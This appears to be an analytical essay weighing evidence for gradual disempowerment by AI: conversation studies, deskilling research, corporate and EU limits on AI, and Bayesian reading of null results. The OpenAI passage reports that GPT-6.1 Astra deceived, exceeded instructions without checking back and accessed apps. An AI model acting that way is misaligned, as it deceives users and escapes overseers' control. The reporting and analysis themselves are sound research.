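*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of whether AI use disempowers people, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It concerns private life more than institutions. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

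They study what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone might ask AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. If the AI misinforms them about the forest, their beliefs become less accurate. If it pressures them into caring less about nature, their value judgments become less authentically their own. If they send a draft that doesn't reflect their position, their action doesn't fit their values.

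Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measure disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In Anthropic's summary, the severe rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations.

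The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary). The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. In the chart, the rate was about 3% for legal and government matters and about 1.2% for business and finance. These last two subjects are closest to the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but the conversations came from consumer accounts, so they are weak evidence of how governments and companies make decisions.

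In some conversations, the researchers found signs that the harm had happened. For instance, some users had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, and others regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret something may never tell the AI.

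The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. On a test set, the AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. An AI that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

The study also has no comparison group of people who don't use AI. Before AI chatbots existed, people asked friends and newspaper columnists whether to leave their partners, and the friends probably often took their side. To show that AI reduces people's control over their lives, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who got advice from other sources.

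The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so this finding comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise may partly reflect a change in which conversations users rate. For example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations (5%) have disempowerment potential, and better models lead to 300 fewer complaints about simple failures. The same 50 conversations would then make up about 7% of the remaining 700. The rate also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift in what people talk about can't explain the whole increase. But complaints about simple failures could have declined within those subjects too.

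Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Ratings were less positive when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether people are in control.

It could also create a feedback loop. If developers train AI to win approval, and users approve of AI that decides for them, each new model might encourage more deference than the last. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this loop. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Developers train AI systems with preference models, which predict which answers people will like. Selecting answers this way did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.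 Training with this preference model would therefore not make the problem much worse or correct it, at least on these artificial prompts.

The study shows that people delegate some very personal decisions to AI, and it offers some signs of dependence, including severe reliance in about one conversation in 2,500. It can't show whether dependence leads to more dependence, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. They would have to follow the same people for months to see whether those who delegated small decisions went on to delegate larger ones.

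### From doing the work to supervising it

People at work often move from doing a task to checking how AI does it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, mostly through interviews. Where these companies used generative AI, lawyers reviewed documents it had processed, doctors checked notes it had written from recordings, and some customer service staff oversaw a chatbot's conversations with customers instead of having their own. The researchers found no significant layoffs and no consistent effect on the skills jobs required.

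Armstrong and Shah compare these roles with older jobs supervising machines. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have demanding, well-paid jobs that most people consider interesting. People who oversee automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs. Office work could come to resemble either, depending largely on whether employers want supervisors to interpret and correct what AI does or just to read through its output.

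People at these companies appear to have remained in control. Employees could largely decide how to use AI, and could avoid it when they didn't trust it. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but would not let it write the replies, because nobody could predict exactly what it would say. A simpler program sent a fixed answer instead.

Less reassuringly, some AI features arrived inside software that companies already used, and neither the companies nor their staff could choose whether to adopt them. Many firms also used AI to predict what their own experts would say, which saved employees from consulting them. An expert who reviews a plan can object to it, but loses that opportunity if colleagues ask the AI instead. The expert's pay would stay the same, and no override rate would record the change. One financial firm worried that its teams were already collaborating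 less.

The study is good evidence of delegation in established companies but weak evidence about control, because Armstrong and Shah did not measure how often supervisors changed AI's decisions or whether those supervisors could have done the work without it. Their sample also leaves out new companies, which could organise themselves around AI from the start. Armstrong and Shah only began to hear about AI agents near the end of their research, and they describe what they saw of them as an incremental change.

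Supervision also depends on experience. At the drug company BMS, staff used AI to help assemble documents for drug approvals. According to Armstrong and Shah, a novice could not do this job by relying on AI, because they would not know whether its output was reliable. Whether people can keep supervising AI this way depends on how using it affects their skills.

### What people can still do without AI

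The most direct way to test for dependence is to take the AI away. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this test at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before AI was introduced, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

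Experienced doctors' detection rate fell by a fifth after a few months of using AI. This would be alarming if the AI use caused it, but the study had no control group, and the patients before and after may have differed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before. Unless the AI was useless or the doctors had become worse even with its help, something else must have changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Lost skill might then explain only part of the fall.

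A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey into groups for mathematics practice. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. They did not think they had learned less, which is a reason to be cautious about Krueger's suggestion of asking people. Students whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers did even better on the practice problems, and the harm to exam scores largely disappeared.

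The students failed to gain a skill, while the Polish doctors may have lost one. Both results point to dependence, but the school experiment is stronger evidence, and it also suggests that the strength of the effect depends on how developers design the tool. Armstrong and Shah cite another study, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for a research task remembered less of their work than those who used a search engine or only their memory. This is weaker evidence of dependence, because people can forget one piece of work and still be able to do the next.

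Losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can't navigate by the stars anymore but have satellite navigation. They argue that a lost skill disempowers people only if they need it to understand the world, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Finding adenomas is a borderline case. A doctor who has lost the skill can still discuss treatment with a patient and respect the patient's wishes, but can't tell when the AI has missed an adenoma. The skills that matter most for the gradual disempowerment argument are those people need to check AI or to manage without it.

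None of these experiments tested whether people who lost skill went on to delegate more. Economic theory offers one reason why they might. In a model summarised by MIT, people who make an effort to learn benefit themselves and also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone shares. AI that gives good answers makes learning less worthwhile for each person, so the shared stock shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but very accurate agents do more harm than good because people stop making the effort that maintains general knowledge. The outcome depends on whether shared knowledge is above or below a critical level.

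This is the closest match to self-reinforcing dependence, but it is a theoretical result. In the model, the harm comes from AI being accurate, so studies of the error-prone chatbots of 2023 and 2024 could find a net benefit even if the model were right about later systems.

Hospitals could supply some of the missing evidence. Where doctors can choose whether to use AI, researchers could measure how each doctor's unaided performance changes and then record how often the doctor uses AI over the following year. If the doctors whose unaided performance fell most went on to use AI for more of their patients, both halves of the loop would be present, and researchers could begin to estimate $g$. But hospitals might also respond to lost skill by scheduling regular sessions without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Greater dependence would then lead to measures that reduce it, and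 $g$ could even be negative.

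## Whether competition defeats attempts to limit AI

A hospital that makes its doctors work some days without AI puts itself at a disadvantage, because they may miss more growths on those days. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually remove such limits, writing that people who resist the pressure to replace humans "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Researchers can already check this part of the argument, because companies and governments have been setting and dropping limits on AI for several years.

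### What the claim predicts

A limit on AI can fail because a company evades it, for example by having a manager sign whatever the AI proposes, or because a government repeals it or keeps postponing it. It can also fail when the people who accept it keep to it but lose influence. A law firm that insists on human drafting might survive with a few loyal clients while its rivals take the rest of the market. A researcher who counted only limits that were evaded, repealed or postponed would miss this kind of failure.

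Kulveit and colleagues propose several limits on AI, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue that would subsidise human work. But they expect these measures to "serve mostly as stopgaps", which might buy time for something more robust. They reason that limits mean giving up value, and the more value people give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the limit. If only some countries adopt a limit, the strongest economies might end up being the ones whose people have the least influence.

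The claim therefore implies that the more a limit puts people at a disadvantage to rivals without it, the sooner they should evade it, drop it or lose ground. Suppose two firms of equal size share a market and only one accepts a limit. If the other grows 2% faster each year as a result, the limited firm still has 48% of the market after four years and 45% after ten. If the other grows 20% faster, the limited firm has 33% after four years and 14% after ten. ChatGPT was released roughly four years ago, so only a limit that slowed growth a great deal would have displaced anyone by now.

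### Jedlička's mechanisms

Jedlička backs his objection that the gradual scenarios leave out corrective feedback with several mechanisms that could slow AI down or reverse its spread.

People respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If a company cuts 500 jobs because of a bad investment but people blame AI, they will still be angry at AI.

Such beliefs start to matter politically when groups organise around them. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union that demanded rules on AI in 2023. He thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than the machine-breakers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects the other side to mobilise. People whose jobs depend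 on AI companies could become "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy.

Institutions also matter, because early decisions can last a very long time, like the distance between rails that a British law set in 1846 to settle a dispute between railway companies. An early rule on AI could become equally hard to undo, but so could an early dependence on AI. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread uniformly, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different laws and traditions. This conflicts with Kulveit and colleagues' view that disempowerment would be global.

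Jedlička calls the most extreme possibility a "social singularity", in which people react so strongly to the AI they expect that they redirect its development before it exists, and might even prevent it from being built.

These mechanisms make a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but resistance can fail. Textile workers resisted power looms, which spread anyway. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His mechanisms can work for or against disempowerment, so hardly any event of 2026 could contradict them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to resist. Protests and new laws therefore fit both accounts, which differ only over whether resistance still works after people have endured its drawbacks for several years.

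### The reply that resistance shifts the burden

The best reply in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is that successful resistance can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI pushes wages down and voters make the state share out the profits. People keep their incomes, but they now depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes, which makes it more of a threat to them. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and watch.

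In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. This may be a small example of a government slowing one of its own leading AI companies despite international competition, which would count slightly against the claim that competition defeats attempts to limit AI. But if officials have a say in who may use the strongest models, the state has also gained power over everyone who wants to use them.

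The reply about shifted burdens works well against redistribution but less well against rules that require people to do the work. If the law requires a human judge in every trial, the state still needs judges, and no burden has shifted. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such rules are expensive and that competition will erode them. Together, their two arguments cover remedies that let AI replace people and remedies that forbid it. But both describe only what *can* happen. Norway's democracy, for example, survived its oil wealth. And if competition doesn't erode expensive rules, the reply about shifted burdens gives no separate reason to expect those rules to fail.

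### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

The best evidence for the competition claim is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

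Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors in that class have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

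Competition was not the only reason. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for any company acting alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but "doesn't seem wrong". He adds that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

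Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had imposed any burden. In the policy, Anthropic describes a world in which one company pauses while others race ahead, and acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen". It kept the safeguards it had already introduced "at reasonable costs", and clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. As the claim predicts, Anthropic kept the limits that were easy to meet and dropped the one that might have become burdensome.

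The pledge might have become hard to keep quite soon. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Earlier versions of the policy had a similar threshold. Under the old pledge, Anthropic would at least have had to consider whether to pause, and the answer would have depended on how good its safeguards were by then.

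OpenAI's record in the same year looks more like evidence against the claim. In August it slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

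OpenAI gave up something by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held Astra back even if it cared only about its customers. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about AI that does the job better than people, and the cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model that worked well.

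The delays were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, although only trusted testers got its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's best public model, so if OpenAI fell behind during the episode, it soon mostly caught up.

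OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If a company's computing power tripled every year, a 20% overhead would set it back by only about two months.

The paused training run may have been the most burdensome of these limits. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that a company holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI therefore accepts much of the reasoning behind the competition claim, and wants rivals to hold back too. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, although agreement may be difficult (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue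 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI also supports international standards for when development should slow or stop in its policy plans, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to change the incentives.

These proposals resemble the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. But they are still only proposals, and companies have a motive for making them, because the idea that no company can stop alone is convenient for a company that doesn't want to stop. An agreement that delayed a profitable model would be much better evidence.

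### What governments and voters did

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, tightened one limit on AI and loosened another. It bans "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

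The postponed duties matter more for gradual disempowerment than the nudification ban does. They include human oversight of high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The ban costs the European economy almost nothing, whereas the high-risk duties would affect thousands of firms. Lawmakers kept the cheaper limit and postponed the more expensive one, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But they delayed the duties by 12 to 16 months rather than repealing them. The technical standards that firms needed to comply were also late, which might have caused a delay even without foreign competition.

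US voters opposed data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject on 3 November 2026, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). This is good evidence that people mobilise, as Jedlička expects.

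Local votes against data centres are weak evidence that towns can limit AI. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A town that turns down a data centre loses some tax revenue, but its residents can go on using AI, and the developer can build elsewhere. The votes will be a better test if suitable sites run short. If developers then persuade state legislatures to overrule the towns, economic power will have defeated a local limit. If the votes stand and developers have to accept slower growth, that will be evidence that local limits can hold even when they slow the industry.

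### How much the events favour either side

The competition claim counts as true here if competition regularly defeats limits on AI within a few years, even when the limits are only moderately expensive, and as false if limits on AI last about as long as limits on other industries. The likelihood ratio of an event is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the claim, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The probabilities in the table are rough judgements.

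| Event in 2026 | Cost of the limit | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause pledge | None yet, possibly high later | 70% | 40% | 1.8 |
| The EU postpones duties for high-risk AI | Moderate | 60% | 45% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Low, about seven weeks | 30% | 40% | 0.8 |
| US voters reject most local data centres | Low for the voters | 65% | 70% | 0.9 |
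| The EU bans nudification apps | Almost none | 85% | 90% | 0.9 |

None of the ratios is far from 1. Even in industries without AI, companies drop voluntary pledges and governments delay rules, so the first two events would be fairly likely anyway. The last two were likely either way because the limits were such a small burden.

If the events were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 1.5, slightly in favour of the claim. But the result depends on which events are in the table. OpenAI's paused training run might have had a probability of 15% if the claim is true and 25% if it is false. Adding it would lower the product to about 0.9, slightly against the claim. Anyone who picks examples for both sides will also get a mixed record, whatever the truth is. A fairer count would start from a list of limits drawn up in advance, such as every binding rule on AI in force in January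 2026, and record what happened to each.

Even a complete list would include only limits that have so far required small sacrifices compared with what stronger AI would offer. Giving up seven weeks of sales is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI that could run a whole company better than its managers. If the threshold version of the argument is right, limits that require small sacrifices should hold up well in 2026, and those that require large ones should fail later.

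### A harder test

A better test would be whether a costly limit lasts for years while competitors operate without it. Researchers would have to estimate the cost beforehand. Otherwise, they could call any limit that survived cheap and any limit that failed expensive. They would also need to check that people obeyed the limit, for example by planting errors to see whether they were caught, and that whoever accepted it did not shrink. If a limit that cost a firm a tenth of its output held for five years, and the firm kept its market share, that would be strong evidence against the competition claim.

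Limits on other technologies have lasted despite competition. Farmers in the European Union have grown almost no genetically modified crops since the 1990s, although farmers in the Americas grow them widely. Public opposition has kept that limit in place at some cost to European agriculture. But the benefits of modified crops are modest compared with those that Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI, so the example shows only that moderately expensive limits can last.

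The EU's oversight duties could provide a test once they apply. A rule that binds every company selling in the EU gives none of them an advantage there. A French bank that must have people review its loan decisions can lose French customers to a rival that skips the review only if the rival breaks the law. A software exporter is more exposed because it also competes in countries without the rule. If limits fail because of competition, they should fail sooner among exporters than among banks, hospitals and courts that mostly serve people at home. If they fail equally fast in both groups, the cause is more likely to be lobbying or convenience.

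Researchers could also follow a single rule over time. An unchanged requirement that a person approve every loan might cost a bank 2% of its profits in 2027 and 20% in 2032, because the AI it restricts would have improved. The rule's cost when banks began to evade it would give a rough idea of how much profit they will give up to keep people in control.

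## How far null and mixed results should change a belief

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. What someone should believe afterwards also depends on how probable the hypotheses seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two, and in its odds form it is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

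Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two hypotheses and $E$ is the evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio. Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ seem equally probable, and you then observe evidence that is four times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_2$. The odds become 4 to 1, so $H_1$ now has a probability of 80%.

### One study, worked through

Suppose a reader who has seen no data assigns a 30% probability to the early-effects version of the gradual disempowerment argument, 30% to the threshold version, and 40% to neither being right. She then reads a study of whether AI has reduced employment or pay for the people whose work it affects most.

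If the early-effects version is true, the study should usually detect erosion, so she puts the chance of a null result at 0.30. The other two hypotheses predict little erosion so early, so she puts the chance of a null at 0.90 under the threshold version, where a few small losses might already show, and at 0.95 if neither version is right. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

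With three hypotheses, the easiest method is to multiply each one's starting probability by the chance of the result if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the products to add up to 100%.

| | Early-effects version | Threshold version | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of a null | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Product for a null | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| After a null | 12% | 36% | 51% |
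| After a positive finding | 81% | 12% | 8% |

The products for a null add up to 0.74, and 0.09 divided by 0.74 is about 12%. (The last two rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

After a null result, her confidence in the argument as a whole falls from 60% to about 49%. The early-effects version loses 18 points, while the threshold version gains 6. A positive result would change her confidence much more, because it is 14 times as probable under the early-effects version as under "neither", whereas a null result is only about three times as probable under "neither" as under the early-effects version.

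The positive finding shifts belief so much only because it is unlikely under the other hypotheses. Suppose the study measures entry-level hiring, which rising interest rates can also depress, and a positive finding has a probability of 0.40 under both of the other hypotheses. After a positive finding, the probabilities are then about 43% for the early-effects version, 24% for the threshold version and 33% for "neither". The finding is still evidence for the early-effects version, but that version remains more likely to be false than true.

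How far a null result moves her depends mostly on how often the study would miss real early effects. If that chance were 0.60 instead of 0.30, the early-effects version would end at 22% instead of 12%. Lowering the chance of a null result under the threshold version from 0.90 to 0.80 would raise the early-effects version only to 13%. The effect of a positive finding depends mostly on how often something else would produce it. Raising the chance that the study detects real early effects from 0.70 to 0.90 would move the early-effects version only from 81% to 84%, while the ambiguous indicator cut that probability almost in half.

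The starting probabilities matter too, including how she divides them between versions of the argument. Two people might both have 60% confidence in gradual disempowerment. If one of them gives 50 of those points to the early-effects version, a null should lower her confidence in the argument to 39%. If the other gives that version only 10 points, the same null should lower hers to 56%. They could argue about what the study shows when they actually disagree about how likely each version was before the study.

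### What a small study can miss

A null result can be evidence only against effects that the study was able to detect. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. It depends on the effect's size relative to the study's standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives power as 80% if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, 50% at two standard errors and 17% at one. At half a standard error, power is about 8%, according to *Intro To retrodesign*, a guide to software that carries out the paper's calculations. The table applies these figures to the worked example, assuming that a study wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time under both of the other hypotheses.

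| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Likelihood ratio of a null (real effect against none) | Early-effects version after a null, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.21 | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.53 | 18% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.87 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.97 | 29% |

The study in the last row returns a null 92% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so a null result from it is almost no evidence against the effect.

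One study can have high power against one claim and low power against another. The Danish estimate of chatbot users' earnings has a standard error of about 1%, so the study would detect a 3% effect more than four times in five, but a 0.5% effect only about 8% of the time. Whether its null result counts against the early-effects version depends on how large the early effects are supposed to be, which Kulveit and colleagues don't specify. A defender who calls every null study too small without naming an effect size has made the claim untestable. Gelman and Carlin agree with earlier critics that researchers often use power calculations made after the fact to excuse null results. They recommend taking the assumed effect size from information outside the study.

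*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of their approach, recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. For disempowerment, this would mean agreeing on the smallest loss of pay or authority that matters, then testing whether the data show a larger loss. Both approaches require someone to choose an effect size before seeing the result.

Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under one point. Even if it were a full point, the survey would have had only about a 6% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (one that would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference). A significant result would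 then exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average, and would point in the wrong direction about one time in five. An early headline about AI and jobs from a small sample could easily exaggerate an effect or get its direction wrong too.

Sorting results into "significant" and "null" also loses information. After adjusting for education, the US payroll study found a 9-point relative fall in young people's employment, with a confidence interval that just included zero, so the result is null by the usual rule. But the standard error is about 5.4 points, which makes the estimate about four times as probable if the true fall is 9 points as if it is zero. This likelihood ratio of four is the highest that any predicted fall could get against zero, and nobody had predicted exactly 9 points. A prediction of 18 points would get a ratio of about 1, since 18 is as far from the estimate as zero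 is.

### Whether absence of evidence is evidence of absence

If one outcome of an experiment would support a hypothesis, another possible outcome must count against it. Strevens (2008) calls this the risk principle in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober used fossils to examine the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often give in answer to a null result. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the idea that they share an ancestor, then searching and not finding one must count against it, at least slightly.

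The worked example is consistent with the principle. The reader sees a 26% chance of a positive finding, which would raise her probability for the early-effects version to 81%, and a 74% chance of a null, which would lower it to 12%. Weighted by those chances, the two outcomes average 30%, her starting probability. If every possible result would make her more confident, she would have made an arithmetic mistake.

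Taken literally, then, the slogan is false. Sober thinks it survives because absence is often *weak* evidence. Most animals leave no fossil that anyone will find, so an expedition that finds none has learned little. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the phrase to an 1895 paper by the geologist Thomas Sheppard, who credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from absence. He denied that the sea had once covered the land where glaciers left foreign rocks, because a sea that high should have left traces all over the country. His argument was reasonable because he had good grounds to expect those traces.

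Strevens adds a difficulty that applies directly to disempowerment. People can agree that an expedition that finds no fossils counts against the intermediate species but disagree about how much. That depends on how the animal lived, how often its remains would have fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right places. People who disagree about these background assumptions will disagree about the strength of the evidence, so they can't tell whether the species never existed or nobody has looked hard enough.

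The reader's figure of 0.30 rests on similar assumptions. Suppose she thinks that, if the early-effects version is true, there is a 20% chance that people are losing their say over decisions while their jobs and pay stay the same. In that case, every study of jobs and pay would return a null. In the other 80% of cases, each study would miss the effect one time in eight. The chance of a null is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125, or 0.30. A colleague who puts the first chance at 50% instead of 20% gets about 0.56, and after the same null he should still give the early-effects version a 21% probability, compared with her 12%. Data on who can overrule AI might settle this disagreement, but more data on pay can't.

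Brewer concludes that treating absence as evidence is worthwhile even when the evidence is weak, because it makes scientists examine the assumptions behind the inference. He describes a dispute among geologists about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some rocks that seem to form only where plates collide are almost entirely missing from before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern takes their absence as evidence that the plates were not moving for much of that time. His opponents reply that such rocks may have eroded, or that a hotter Earth may have destroyed them. Stern answers that other traces of plate movement survive from an even earlier period, so traces from the years in between should have survived too.

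This is good advice about what to study next, but it doesn't make the absence stronger evidence. Researchers studying AI can run a check much like Stern's by testing whether their method detects an effect that should be there. The Danish study did this when it detected chatbot users' moves into new occupations.

### Ten studies of the same years

The likelihood ratios of all the published studies can be multiplied together only if the studies are independent. If ten independent studies each had a 0.30 chance of a null under the early-effects version, the chance of ten nulls would be about six in a million, and the reader would have to lower the probability of that version from 30% to about one in 200,000.

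That would be a serious mistake if the studies share a weakness. Suppose all ten measure jobs or pay. In the 20% of cases where people lose their say but keep their salaries, all ten return nulls together, so the chance of ten nulls under the early-effects version is about 0.20. For simplicity, suppose false alarms also share a cause, so the chance of ten nulls stays at 0.90 under the threshold version and 0.95 under "neither". The first null lowers the probability of the early-effects version from 30% to 12%, and the other nine together lower it only to about 8%. Nearly all of that 8% is the possibility that people are losing influence in ways that pay doesn't show, which an eleventh study of pay would not test.

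Early studies of AI and work cover nearly the same years, when interest rates were high and hiring was slow, and many describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. If those chatbots were too weak to change what employers needed, every competent study of them should find little effect, no matter how many are done. Studies that share a confounder can also agree on an apparent effect that AI did not cause. For example, a general slump in graduate hiring would appear in both payroll and government records, even though they are separate sources of data.

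A new study therefore adds most when it could fail for different reasons than existing studies. Data from another country help if the main worry is interest rates, but help less if it is the chatbots, because Danes and Americans use the same ones. A study of how AI agents affect firms in 2027, or of how often officials can still overrule AI, would add more than several more studies of pay in 2024.

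A series of null results can also hide a small real effect that each study was too weak to detect. *Too good to be false* adapts a standard test to check for such missed effects. If there were no effect in any of the studies, their *p*-values (roughly, how easily chance could explain each estimate) should be spread evenly across the range that counts as null. If too many fall just short of significance, at least one study has probably missed a real effect. But the test assumes the studies are independent, so a shared confounder could produce the same pattern.

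### Reading a mixed record

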